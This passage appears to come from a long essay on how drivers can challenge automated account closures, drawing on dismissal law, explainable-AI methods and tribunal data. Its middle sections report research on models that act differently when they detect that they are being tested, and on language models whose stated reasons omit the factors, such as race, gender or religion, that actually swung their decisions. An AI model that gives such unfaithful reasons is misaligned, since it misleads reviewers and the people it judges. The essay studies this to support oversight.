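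The new evidence must also be independent of the flag. Among guilty drivers, and separately among innocent ones, the flag shouldn't make that evidence any more likely. If the detector already used the fact that the car stayed still, the platform would be counting that fact twice. A second detector trained on the same trips may repeat the first one's mistakes, and if it flags the same 293 people, it adds no new evidence. The driver's own account is often the best source of new evidence because the detector never had it. This is a practical reason to hold the kind of hearing Loudermill won.

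Getting past 50% isn't always enough, as the airport queue showed. The trip logs raise the odds and also concern something this driver did.

### Explanations that find errors nearby

A driver who can't check the detector might ask for an explanation of the flag and look for mistakes in it. Computer scientists have often recommended this, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue that it gives people much less than they need.

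A person can compare three popular kinds of explanation with common sense. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for a model to decide otherwise. It can clash with the expectation that very similar people should get the same answer. A method called LIME makes small changes to the person's data, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple formula that shows whether each input raised or lowered the output. The result can clash with expectations such as that a higher income should help. An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same answer to similar cases, whatever else is true of them. It might be "a rating below 4.3 and more than ten cancellations", and a driver might object that five clean years should outweigh both.

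Their example of such a clash comes from German credit data. The model rejected an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for 38 more should not make anyone a better risk. The researchers searched all the rejected applicants for the closest case, and they had deliberately built a poor model. It was right 68% of the time on data where calling everybody creditworthy would be right about 70% of the time. The example therefore shows that such results can happen, but it doesn't show that they are common in the models banks use.

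Even a real oddity doesn't prove that the decision was wrong. Here is a simplified version of their proof. Suppose a bank should lend to people with at least a 50% chance of repaying, but its faulty model approves only those whose chance is between 25% and 75%. The model rejects an applicant with a 20% chance. She learns from a counterfactual explanation that she would have got the loan at 26%. She says, correctly, that it makes no sense to treat 20% and 26% so differently. But the bank was right to reject her, and its mistake is lending to the person at 26%.

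LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. In the same bank, the model's estimate falls as an applicant's real chance of repaying rises from 50% to 75%, so LIME would show that being a better risk lowers the score. The estimates certainly contain an error, but the bank still correctly lends to all of these people. Like a counterfactual, an anchor that conflicts with a good reason can show that some similar person got the wrong decision, but not that this applicant did.

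All of this relies on common sense, which is often wrong. A lender can justifiably treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old can legally take out the loan. A very high income may come from unstable self-employment, so it doesn't always make a loan safer.

A reviewer could still look more closely when an explanation is strange. But most models have errors somewhere, so if one oddity were enough to reverse a decision, hardly any would stand.

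### Evidence that can reverse a decision

The three grounds on which Freiesleben and colleagues would reverse a decision do reach the decision itself.

One is disagreement between equally good models. Anyone who trains a model makes some arbitrary choices, such as the random number that starts the process. Different choices give models that perform equally well overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose the platform could just as easily have ended up with any of 100 fraud models, and 70 of them flag a certain driver while 30 do not. If flagging is the right answer on the recorded facts, 30 models are wrong about this driver. If it is the wrong answer, 70 are. Either way, a platform that picked one of them at random had at least a 30% chance of picking one that gets this driver wrong. In general the minimum chance of error is the smaller of the two shares:

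minimum chance of error = min(share that flag, share that do not)

This figure can never be higher than 50%, so disagreement alone can't prove that a decision is more likely wrong than right. That limit matters less if the platform has the burden of proof. When the models split almost evenly, the driver lost the account because of a random number, and no tribunal would accept that as a reason. A split of 95 to 5 gives the driver much weaker grounds for complaint.

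All 100 models may agree and still be wrong if they learned from the same lopsided records, for example because the platform's staff mostly investigated drivers from certain neighbourhoods. The platform might also be tempted to compare only models that agree with its decision, so the researchers want it to choose the models at random, without regard to the person complaining.

Wrong input data is a more familiar ground for challenging a decision. A lender may have mixed up two people with the same name, or a platform may have recorded trips by a driver's cousin as the driver's own. If the person proves the correct facts and the model gives a different answer with them, the decision should be overturned. The decision maker can hardly object without casting doubt on its own model. To bring such a challenge, people need to see the data held about them and be able to rerun the model with corrections.

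Neglected overruling facts are facts that the model did not use and that would change the answer. For example, a professor's software flags an essay as machine-written, and the student produces handwritten notes and a version history showing the text grow over three weeks. The software may have given the right odds for essays like this one, but the professor now has evidence that the software lacked. The researchers prove that, for ideal models, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions.

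Considering new facts comes closest to showing what happened, and it is the hardest to automate. The platform has no model that takes a passenger's threatening phone call as input, so a person has to weigh it. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that the affected person would have to explain why the new fact matters, and that the result is often a negotiation. Dismissal law does better here, because under Burchell the employer should look for such facts before it decides. A driver likewise shouldn't have to find out alone that login records exist.

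Training extra models and answering every objection would cost money, and letting people test a model could expose business secrets. The researchers reply that if a decision maker can't afford to support challenges, perhaps it shouldn't automate the decision. This is persuasive for decisions to close accounts, but less so for small ones, such as refusing a refund of a few pounds, where most people would prefer a quick answer that is occasionally wrong.

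### Letting people question the model

Huang and Grote are a little more hopeful about counterfactual explanations. They ask only for enough evidence to trigger a review. They also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside. If a rejected applicant learns that "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview", the applicant may have enough evidence to demand a review, even if the model treats racial groups similarly on average.

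That sentence is hard to get because many counterfactuals are true of any one decision. Their invented applicant Kenji would have got the job with another year's experience, and he would also have got it if he were white. Programs that generate counterfactuals usually look for the smallest change, and an employer would rather tell him about the experience. Checking every possibility takes many tests, because a model might not favour white applicants or men in general but still favour white men. With ten such characteristics there are 1,023 combinations to test, even if each has only one alternative.

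Sometimes even the right counterfactual isn't enough. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, brought a discrimination complaint after personality tests kept him out of low-skill service jobs. Knowing that a better test score would have got him an interview would help him, but he would still have to show that his illness had lowered his score and that, as his earlier job reports suggested, it didn't affect his work.

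Counterfactuals also handle two common kinds of failure badly. In one, a sound general pattern doesn't fit the person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan for whom a hospital's model predicts chronic fatigue. The explanation is that his risk would be lower if he ate meat. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. He can use the explanation only if he knows all this. The example is awkward because thalassaemia itself often causes anaemia and fatigue, so a doctor might reach the same prediction for a different reason, and disproving the model's reason wouldn't necessarily change the result.

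The other failure is wrong data. Aisha, the mortgage applicant with the incorrect debt figure, would notice the error if the bank told her the ratio she needed and she saw that she already met it. But the bank's explanation might instead be about her savings or the size of the loan, so checking the data with her is the better safeguard.

Huang and Grote propose letting affected people question the model themselves, several times. A driver could ask whether the detector would still have flagged the account without the trips on 9 and 12 March, or with a different home address. This would stop the platform from choosing only the explanations that suit it, and let drivers use facts about their own lives that the platform doesn't know.

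The number of questions has to be limited, because someone with unlimited queries could reconstruct the model or work out private information about other people. A fraudster could find out how many false cancellations go unnoticed. An independent reviewer could reduce these risks by running the driver's questions on the saved model and reporting only whether the decision changes. Drivers would learn less than if they ran the tests themselves, but usually enough to tell whether a disputed trip mattered.

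With only ten questions, people also need to know which ones to ask. Huang and Grote compare this to a patient with a headache who knows all their habits but not which one is the cause. They suggest case workers who understand the model and have seen earlier disputes, and they admit that this would be expensive. In unionised workplaces, union representatives do much the same job for workers facing dismissal. Most app drivers have no union, so the platform or the state would have to pay for case workers, who would need to be independent of whoever closed the account.

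## Checking that the stated reason is the real one

A platform can prove that a driver wrongly took six cancellation fees and still have closed the account for another reason. Perhaps the driver was organising a strike, and a manager searched the trip logs for an excuse. The fees would then be a pretext, a stated reason that wasn't the real one. Pretexts are most effective when they are true, so good evidence for the stated reason doesn't rule out a pretext.

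### How courts look for a pretext

Under employment at will, only a forbidden reason makes a dismissal illegal, so American discrimination cases often depend on what the real reason was. Courts mostly follow a method from *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas had laid off Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist. He then took part in a protest that blocked roads to its plant. When he later applied for a job, the company rejected him, citing the protest.

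The method has three steps:

1. The worker proves some basic facts that make discrimination plausible. In a dismissal case, these might be that he is Black, was qualified for the job and lost it, and that the employer then gave it to someone else.
2. The employer produces evidence of a lawful reason. It doesn't have to convince the court that the reason is true, but it loses if it offers none.
3. The worker proves that the stated reason was a pretext for discrimination.

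In Green's case, the US Supreme Court thought the most useful evidence at the last step would be that the company had employed white workers who had done something equally serious.

Twenty years later, in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993; opinions on FindLaw), the Court had to decide what happens when a worker shows that the employer's reason is false but can't show what the real one was. Melvin Hicks, a Black shift commander at a halfway house in Missouri, had a satisfactory record until he got new bosses in January 1984. By June they had suspended, reprimanded and demoted him, then finally dismissed him for threatening his supervisor during an argument.

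The trial judge didn't believe the employer. Hicks was the only supervisor it had punished for his subordinates' mistakes, colleagues had gone unpunished for worse violations, and his own supervisor had deliberately provoked the argument. But the judge thought Hicks's supervisor might simply have disliked him. Two Black members sat on the board that recommended disciplining Hicks, and the Black subordinates who had broken the rules went unpunished. The judge found that Hicks had proved "the existence of a crusade to terminate him", but not that race was the motive.

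The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that disproving the employer's reason allows a court to infer discrimination but doesn't require it to. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that the law punishes discrimination, not lying. He added that a company usually has to rely on what the employee who made the decision says about their own state of mind, and a court can disbelieve that account without anyone having lied.

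Justice Souter objected that workers would now have to disprove reasons the employer had never given. He also pointed out that an employer that can't find out why it dismissed someone has to make up a reason, because it loses at the second step if it gives none. A platform whose staff don't know why a model flagged a driver would be in much the same position.

Under just cause, Hicks would probably have won, since a personal crusade isn't a good reason for dismissal either. Seiner argues that, for this reason, a just-cause law would make much of discrimination law unnecessary, at least for dismissals. Just cause would also suit deactivated drivers, who are even less likely than Hicks was to discover the real reason. If the platform's stated reason turns out to be false, the deactivation should be overturned without the driver having to prove the real one.

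### What gives a false reason away

Lawyers look for a few familiar signs that the stated reason is not the real one. The employer may change its account, citing misconduct at first and poor performance by the time of the hearing. It may have treated comparable people better, as happened in Hicks's case. The timing may be suspicious, as when a worker with ten good years gets a first warning the week after making a complaint. Or the employer may have skipped part of its usual procedure, such as an interview that everyone else gets. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so lawyers try to find several signs.

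All of these checks can also be used on the people who run a platform's software. If drivers strike on Monday and the platform lowers its fraud threshold on Wednesday, a reviewer should ask why. Comparing drivers is easier than comparing factory workers, because the reviewer can search the logs for every driver who took six such fees and see how many are still driving.

These checks work much less well on the software itself. A model has no grudge against the driver and never skips a step, so its decision can look regular even if it was based mostly on the driver's neighbourhood.

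Asking the person who signed off on a decision may not reveal the real reason either. In *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Jhuti* (2019), a manager dismissed a worker for what she honestly believed was poor performance. She didn't know that the worker's line manager had invented it because the worker had blown the whistle. The UK Supreme Court held that the whistleblowing was the real reason for the dismissal. Staff who approve a model's recommendations are in a similar position, and their honesty shows only what they believed.

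### Explaining a score

A program such as LIME estimates how each input affected a model's score. It can expose or rule out a pretext only if its estimates are faithful to the model, and two experiments from the early 2020s showed why this shouldn't be assumed.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six explanation methods to the same models, using four datasets that included criminal records and loan applications. The methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most, and sometimes about whether an input had raised or lowered the score. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered such disagreements in their own work. There was no accepted way to decide which method was right.

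The other experiment showed that a dishonest developer can do worse. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) used records of 6,172 people to build a model that labelled criminal defendants high-risk purely because they were Black. SHAP is another popular method that, like LIME, tests a model on altered versions of a person's data. These versions often don't resemble any real person's data, so the researchers trained a detector to recognise them. The model used race for real defendants but switched to an irrelevant input when the detector spotted a test. LIME then reported the irrelevant input as the main factor in decisions that were actually based on race. Volkswagen cheated diesel emissions tests in much the same way. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool than LIME.

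Researchers have since made this trick harder by generating more realistic test data, but even honest explanations can be unreliable. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, proved that some popular methods, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model will respond when an input changes. Running the model repeatedly with different inputs can work better. If a driver wants to know whether an address mattered, the platform can change the address and look at the new score.

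### What a language model writes about its reasons

Language models seem to avoid the problem because they can give reasons in words. Many write out their reasoning step by step before they answer. Newer models often do this in a separate section, usually called thinking, which the user may never see. A platform could give such a model a driver's trip logs, messages and warnings, ask whether to close the account, and keep the reasoning as its record of why the decision was made.

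That record is useful only if it mentions what actually changed the answer. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that researchers can test without looking inside the model. They make one change, Δ, to the input and run the model again. Let *Y* be the original decision and *Y′* the new one. The new explanation is faithful about Δ in either of these cases:

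*Y′* ≠ *Y*, and the explanation mentions Δ

*Y′* = *Y*, and the explanation does not mention Δ

An explanation can therefore fail by leaving out something that mattered or by citing something that didn't.

Stated reasons often leave out factors that influenced the decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models real résumés and changed only the signals of the candidate's race or gender. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often for Black and female candidates. The researchers read its reasoning for the 63 résumés where this change flipped the decision and found that the model never acknowledged race or gender as a factor.

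In a larger experiment, *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. They had a language model suggest factors that might influence the decisions, then created pairs of applications that differed in one factor. They counted a factor as hidden if it shifted decisions by more than chance would explain and the model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the responses where the decision flipped. They found hidden factors in all seven models. Gender was a hidden factor in hiring for five of them, which favoured women. Some models also gave weight to fluency in Spanish or English, or to a formal writing style.

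One of their examples looks very much like a human pretext. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected a loan application, then approved it after the researchers changed one sentence about the applicant's religion. Both times its reasoning discussed the applicant's debts, which it treated as too serious to overlook when rejecting the application and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness when approving it. Anyone who read only the rejection would have seen a sensible reason that fitted the file. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped.

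The researchers checked their method by telling a model to apply certain biases and either hide or state them. The method detected 85% of the hidden biases and never wrongly reported a stated one as hidden. But it can only find factors that a person or program has proposed for testing, and it can't determine whether a hidden factor is unfair. Formal writing, for example, might be a legitimate consideration for some jobs.

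Models also differ a great deal in how often their reasoning acknowledges what changed their answers. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to particular answers. When a hint changed the answer, the worst model's reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% of cases and the best model's in 89.9%. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did. A planted hint is fairly conspicuous, and a model could probably omit a driver's postcode more easily, since it is one detail in a long file.

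A platform that saves a model's final answer but not its thinking loses much of the evidence that could be used against the platform. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the two texts in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model. In 55.4% of them, the hint was mentioned in the thinking but not in the final answer, while the reverse happened in only 0.5%. These figures come from a keyword search, and mentioning a hint is less than admitting that it changed the answer.

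Models can also make the opposite mistake, citing something that made no difference. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) describes tests that changed one feature of a situation at a time. When a probability was raised, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92–97% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. When the framing of a report was changed, models reversed between half and four-fifths of the selected decisions but mentioned the framing only 20–68% of the time. Part of the gap may be because numbers are easier to name than wording. A person can also reasonably mention a fact, give it some weight and reach the same decision. But a reviewer can't assume that the facts a model discusses most are the ones that determined its decision.

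### Looking inside the model

If a language model's written reasons are incomplete, researchers might try to read the real ones from its activations, the long lists of numbers it produces as it works. Interpretability researchers study what these numbers represent.

Interpretability researchers now have more modest goals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and now concentrate on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

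Part of Anthropic's motive is that written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The newest models may therefore have higher omission rates than those measured in older models, although the tasks are different.

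The most promising tools turn activations into ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. If the second model succeeds, the description must have preserved useful information. In checks on Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested but its written output didn't mention it. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey considers them too unreliable to be the main defence.

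They are also weak at showing what caused the decision, which is what a driver would want to know. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked an AI system to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour. It did no better with any of three tools for reading activations than with the transcript alone. The tools usually picked up both the relevant fact and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool's output explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour.

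If such a tool showed that a platform's model had represented a driver as an immigrant, a reviewer would have a reason to test whether that affected the decision. The finding alone wouldn't prove that it did, just as a manager's knowing a worker's religion doesn't prove that the manager acted on it.

### Whether people do any better

This again raises the worry about a double standard that Huang and Grote describe. If people accept a manager's reasons without a brain scan, it seems unfair to reject a model's reasons because nobody can verify them by looking inside the model.

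The reasons people give deserve some suspicion. In an experiment published in 2005 on what they called choice blindness, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected at most 26% of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that appeared only in the photograph they had rejected.

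Choosing a face in a few seconds is very different from dismissing someone after an investigation, but the experiment supports Scalia's point that a witness can sincerely misstate their own motives. For example, managers who favour candidates from their old university may believe they are responding to good interviews.

A tribunal can test an employer's stated reason without knowing what the employer was thinking. It asks whether the reason is good enough for dismissal and whether it fits the record, including how the employer treated other people. A reviewer can ask the same questions about a closed account, and the answers will often be enough. If the driver took the fees, the rule was clear, and the platform closes every account with that record, it matters little what the model's explanation leaves out.

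The objection is therefore right that nobody should have to explain a model's workings completely before relying on it, but that doesn't mean a reviewer should accept a model's stated reason as readily as a manager's. A platform can delete a worker's religion from a file and rerun the model, whereas nobody can make a manager forget it and decide the case again. Researchers have sent employers matching résumés under different names, but that shows how employers treat applicants in general, not why one manager dismissed one worker.

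Tribunals would expect an employer to check security footage before dismissing someone for theft, but only if the employer had cameras, so using this test isn't a double standard. The test is also fairly cheap. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues built a system that looks for the cause of an odd response by editing the prompt and running the model again. A full investigation with 5 to 15 edits cost about $1 to $2, or less than a tenth of that with a cheaper investigating model.

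### Changing one fact and running the model again

In one investigation, a model called Gemma made a mistake about a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code used the names "max" and "min" for two numbers that weren't a maximum and a minimum. When the investigating system renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names were the likely cause.

Suppose a platform uses a language model to recommend closing accounts, and its reasoning about our driver mentions only the six cancellation fees. The driver suspects that the address mattered. An independent reviewer takes the saved model, the exact instructions and the driver's file, and runs several versions of the file 30 times each. The results might look like this:

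| Version of the file | Runs that recommend closing the account |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 27 of 30 |
| Six disputed trips replaced with ordinary trips | 2 of 30 |
| Different surname | 27 of 30 |
| Different model of phone | 26 of 30 |
| Address in another neighbourhood | 9 of 30 |

The fees were a real reason, because the model rarely recommends closure without them. But the reasoning left out the address, and a driver elsewhere who took the same six fees would usually keep the account. The platform can't defend that difference by pointing to the fees, since both drivers took them. With an ordinary fraud model that always gives the same score for the same input, running each version once is enough. If changing only the address lowers the score from 41 to 36, and the threshold is 40, the address changed the outcome.

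The reviewer has to run the unchanged file first. If the saved model doesn't normally reproduce the original recommendation, the reviewer may have the wrong version or be missing part of the input. A platform could also supply a cleaner model for the test than the one it uses on drivers, so the reviewer should check the supplied model against other past cases too.

The change of phone is a control, which shows how much the answer changes when the reviewer alters something that shouldn't matter. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, shows why the control is necessary. Rastogi asked small language models to choose between short profiles, for instance to find the film whose director died later, and to explain why they had ruled one out. If the stated reason was that a profile didn't mention the director's death, Rastogi added a sentence about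 one and asked again. In a separate run, Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

In one group of three models, the stated reason seemed to matter. When only one of the two sentences made a model switch to the rejected option, it was the relevant sentence about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. But this result didn't clearly hold with three other models, or with six options instead of four. With six options, even the irrelevant sentence had more effect in the profile the model had criticised than in one it hadn't mentioned. Without a control, a reviewer might mistake this sort of effect for proof that the stated reason was real.

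Whether a model shows bias can also depend on the exact instructions. Karvonen and Marks found that three leading models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points when the instructions described Meta's company culture and asked for a plain yes or no. The gap disappeared when they asked for reasoning first, then returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. A platform that tests its model with simplified instructions could honestly report that it found no bias.

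A rerun can still miss the influence of a fact that other details in the file reveal. If the reviewer changes a driver's surname but leaves messages in Polish, the model can still infer where the driver comes from. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured candidates whose résumés mentioned historically Black colleges, even when the résumés had no names. The reviewer has to change every detail that reveals the fact, but a heavily edited file may no longer describe a plausible person. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of their proposed factors because the edits changed too much else.

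Removing one reason at a time can also mislead the reviewer. If the six fees and a shared account would each have led the model to recommend closure, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the reviewer might conclude that neither mattered when either was enough. Removing both at once would reveal the mistake.

A factor that shifts approvals by 3.7 percentage points leaves most decisions unchanged, so it takes hundreds or thousands of files to detect. Rerunning one driver's file with a different address can show that the address was decisive for that driver, but if the decision stays the same, the address could still affect decisions about other drivers.

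### Which reasons a reviewer can use

A reviewer doesn't need to run every test in every case. The driver could name one or two suspected factors, and the platform could test a short standard list of forbidden factors, such as race and taking part in a strike. How much the reviewer can trust a stated reason depends on where it came from.

| Stated reason | What the reviewer can rely on | Check |
|---|---|---|
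| A written rule that the software applied | It shows why the software acted | Run the saved rules on the saved inputs |
| A list of the inputs that mattered most | It suggests what to test | Change those inputs in the saved model |
| A language model's written reasoning | Its claims about the driver, if the records support them, but not its silence about other factors | Rerun the model without the stated reason, then with each suspected factor changed |
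| A reading of the model's internal activity | It suggests hidden factors to test | Rerun the model with those factors changed |
| A staff member's account | As much as fits the record | Look at similar drivers, the timing, and how often this person overrules the software |

The last row matters even when the software passes every test, because rerunning the software tells a reviewer nothing about the person who signed off or the manager who set the threshold. A manager who wants to get rid of strike organisers could leave the model unchanged and approve only its recommendations to dismiss organisers. The reviewer would have to catch that the old way, by finding drivers the model flagged but the manager didn't dismiss.

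Sometimes the platform can't rerun the model because it has deleted it or a supplier has withdrawn it. The platform can still win if the trip records prove the six fees and it has closed the accounts of other drivers who did the same. If those drivers kept their accounts and the platform can't show how this driver's case was different, it hasn't proved that the fees were the reason.

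## Reviewing the decision and correcting it

Someone must decide whether the platform has proved its reason and have the power to undo the closure if it hasn't. Dismissal law offers several kinds of reviewer, who differ mainly in their standard of review, which is how far they may replace the employer's judgment with their own.

### Who hears the case

A dismissed worker usually starts with an internal appeal to a more senior manager. That manager can look at everything again and change any part of the decision, often within weeks. But the manager works for the employer and may have to contradict a colleague.

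An American union member can then go to an arbitrator, whom the union and the employer choose together. The arbitrator hears witnesses and, unless the contract says otherwise, decides whether dismissal was the right penalty. Courts rarely overturn the arbitrator's decision, so the rulings against S.D. Warren's arbitrators were unusual.

A British employee goes to a state-run employment tribunal, which also hears witnesses but gives the employer much more latitude over the penalty. A court reviewing an American public agency usually hears no witnesses. It examines the agency's own reasons and, if they are inadequate, normally sends the case back, as happened to the SEC in 1943.

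Some platforms offer arbitration too, but it can be very different from union arbitration. Bajgiran, a Harvard law student writing on the labour blog OnLabor, describes the process for drivers on Amazon's delivery app, Flex. They have ten days to appeal against a termination, can't work in the meantime, and report that bots answer them. A driver who loses can request arbitration, typically for a $200 filing fee. These reports come largely from drivers' own posts, and drivers who were reinstated probably post less. Even if arbitration were free and the arbitrator perfectly independent, it might not help, because arbitrators apply the contract. If the contract lets the company end a driver's access for any reason, the arbitrator has no just-cause standard to apply.

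### One foreman, two results

The British standard comes from the Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *Iceland Frozen Foods Ltd v Jones* (1982). Iceland had dismissed a night-shift foreman for failing to operate the security system and for taking part in an attempt to deceive the company. A tribunal thought the dismissal unreasonable. The appeal judges explained that a tribunal must decide whether dismissal fell within the "band of reasonable responses" open to a reasonable employer, not what it would have done in the employer's place.

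Here is a simpler version of the foreman's case, without the deception. A foreman with nine clean years forgets to set the alarm one night. Nobody steals anything, and he admits the mistake the next morning. The employer investigates properly and dismisses him.

A British tribunal would probably reason that some sensible employers would give the foreman a final warning, while others, with warehouse stock to protect, would dismiss him. Both fall within the band of reasonable responses, so the dismissal is fair even if the judge would have kept him on.

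An American arbitrator would consider whether this lapse was enough to justify dismissing him. Nine clean years, no loss and no earlier warning all count in his favour. The arbitrator might well replace the dismissal with a two-week suspension and order the employer to take him back, with pay for the rest of the time he was out of work. Both reviewers accept the same facts and may even hold the same opinion of the penalty, but they reach opposite results because only the arbitrator can act on that opinion.

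Tribunals find this restraint difficult. In *R & M Gaskarth v Campbell*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal found that a tribunal had wrongly substituted its own view for the employer's. The Appeal Tribunal itself tried to loosen the rule in 2000. Brightmine records that it held in *Midland Bank v Madden* that a tribunal was free to substitute its own view on whether dismissal was a reasonable response. The Court of Appeal restored the band later that year. According to a later judgment on BAILII, a free database of British case law, the tribunal does not decide whether the dismissal was "objectively reasonable", only whether it fell within the band. Since 2002 the courts have also applied the band to the employer's investigation.

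Defenders of the band usually argue that a manager knows the warehouse, its stock and its foreman better than a judge who spends two days on the case. The band also makes results more predictable, which matters because results in the Minnesota arbitration study depended partly on which arbitrator heard the case.

The main problem is that employers' habits help to define what is reasonable. If most warehouses dismissed people for one forgotten alarm, a tribunal would find it hard to call that unreasonable. The problem would be worse in ride-hailing, where two or three companies may share nearly the whole market and have similar terms, so a band based on their practices would permit almost anything they do.

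The argument about local knowledge is also weak when software flags the account. Nobody at the platform has met the driver, and the reviewer can read the same trip records as the fraud team. A rule for platforms should therefore let the reviewer decide the facts afresh. The reviewer could give some weight to the platform's published scale of penalties, because thousands of drivers need consistent treatment, but should be able to reject a penalty that is too harsh for what this driver did.

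British tribunals already make a fresh decision for another large group, people who appeal against a refusal of disability benefit. The tribunal decides whether the person qualified at the time of the official's decision, not whether a reasonable official could have refused.

### What happens to the claims

The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) shows how often those fresh decisions differ from the official ones. Between April and June 2026, the social security tribunal decided about 20,000 cases at a hearing and changed the result in the claimant's favour in 60% of them. The figure was 67% for Personal Independence Payment, the main disability benefit for adults of working age, and 45% for Universal Credit.

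Most of these claimants had already been through an internal review, because they normally have to ask the department to reconsider before they can appeal. So in most of the cases that reached a hearing, the tribunal found a mistake that the department's own review had not corrected. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 60% figure doesn't apply to all benefit decisions. The tribunal may also hear evidence that the official never had. The figures cover benefit decisions generally, so they can't show whether software makes more mistakes than officials. They are still a good reason not to make a platform's internal appeal final.

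The benefit appeals took an average of 37 weeks. A driver earning $900 a week, like Steve McDougall in Massachusetts, would lose $33,300 in income if he went that long without work.

Employment tribunals are under even more strain. Linklaters' *Employment tribunal claims* reports that unfair dismissal claims rose from about 10,700 to almost 21,000 in a single year. According to the Ministry of Justice, tribunals received 14,000 individual employment claims of all kinds between April and June 2026 and finished only 6,100, while another 70,000 were waiting. At that rate, clearing the queue would take nearly three years even with no new claims. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says tribunals are already setting hearing dates in 2027 and 2028, by which time witnesses may have left the company or forgotten what happened. Platforms that keep a saved copy of their model have some advantage here, because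 the copy does not change during the wait.

Few claims get as far as a judgment. The *Statistical bulletin* from Acas, the public body that tries to settle workplace disputes, reports that 80% of cases did not proceed to a hearing in early 2026. Many workers settle and some give up, so the number who win before a judge is a poor measure of how many had a good case. Citation's *Employment tribunal claims 2025*, a guide for employers, counts 650 awards for unfair dismissal in 2023/24. The median award was £6,746 and the average £13,749, according to the law firm Morton Fraser MacRoberts (2026). There are no later figures because the ministry has suspended them while it combines data from two computer systems.

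Reinstatement is rarer still. For years, British tribunals have ordered it in fewer than one in a hundred successful claims, whereas in arbitration it is the normal remedy. Nearly half of the workers in the Minnesota sample won, and they could generally expect to get their jobs back, though often without some or all of the lost pay. Unions don't take every case to arbitration and may drop the weak ones, so these workers may have had better cases than the average tribunal claimant, but the difference in remedies is too large for that to explain much of it.

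### The job or the money

British law puts reinstatement first. A tribunal that finds a dismissal unfair must explain reinstatement to the worker and, if the worker wants it, consider ordering it, taking into account whether a return is practicable. By the time of the hearing, the employer may have hired someone else, the worker may have found another job, or the two sides may dislike each other too much to work together. An employer that disobeys a reinstatement order pays extra compensation, but nobody can force it to take the worker back.

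Hardly any of this applies to a driver's account. The driver has no supervisor to face and no replacement to displace, and the platform can restore the account in seconds. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes a judgment in which the court nullified Uber's dismissal of a group of drivers and ordered the company to reinstate them. Uber had not appeared to defend the case, so the judgment is weak authority on the law, but it shows that the remedy is easy to specify. It is harder to check that a reinstated driver gets as many trip offers as before, and a platform could reopen the account but retaliate by sending the driver very little work.

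The alternative is compensation, which British law has limited. From April 2025 the main award for an ordinary unfair dismissal was capped at the lower of £118,223 and a year's pay. For most people the limit was a year's pay, so someone on £25,000 could recover no more than £25,000 in lost earnings, even if they were out of work for two years while waiting for a hearing. The cap ends on 1 January 2027.

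Tribunals also reduce awards. They do so if the worker's own conduct contributed to the dismissal or if the worker made too little effort to find other work. The most important reduction for AI decisions comes from the case of a van driver named Polkey. His employer called him in, told him without warning or consultation that he was redundant, and sent him home the same day. In *Polkey v AE Dayton Services* (1987), the House of Lords held that an employer can't usually make such a dismissal fair by arguing that consultation would have changed nothing. But the tribunal can consider that argument when it sets the compensation, and it reduces the award by the chance that a fair procedure would have ended in dismissal anyway:

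compensation = loss × (1 − chance of dismissal after a fair procedure)
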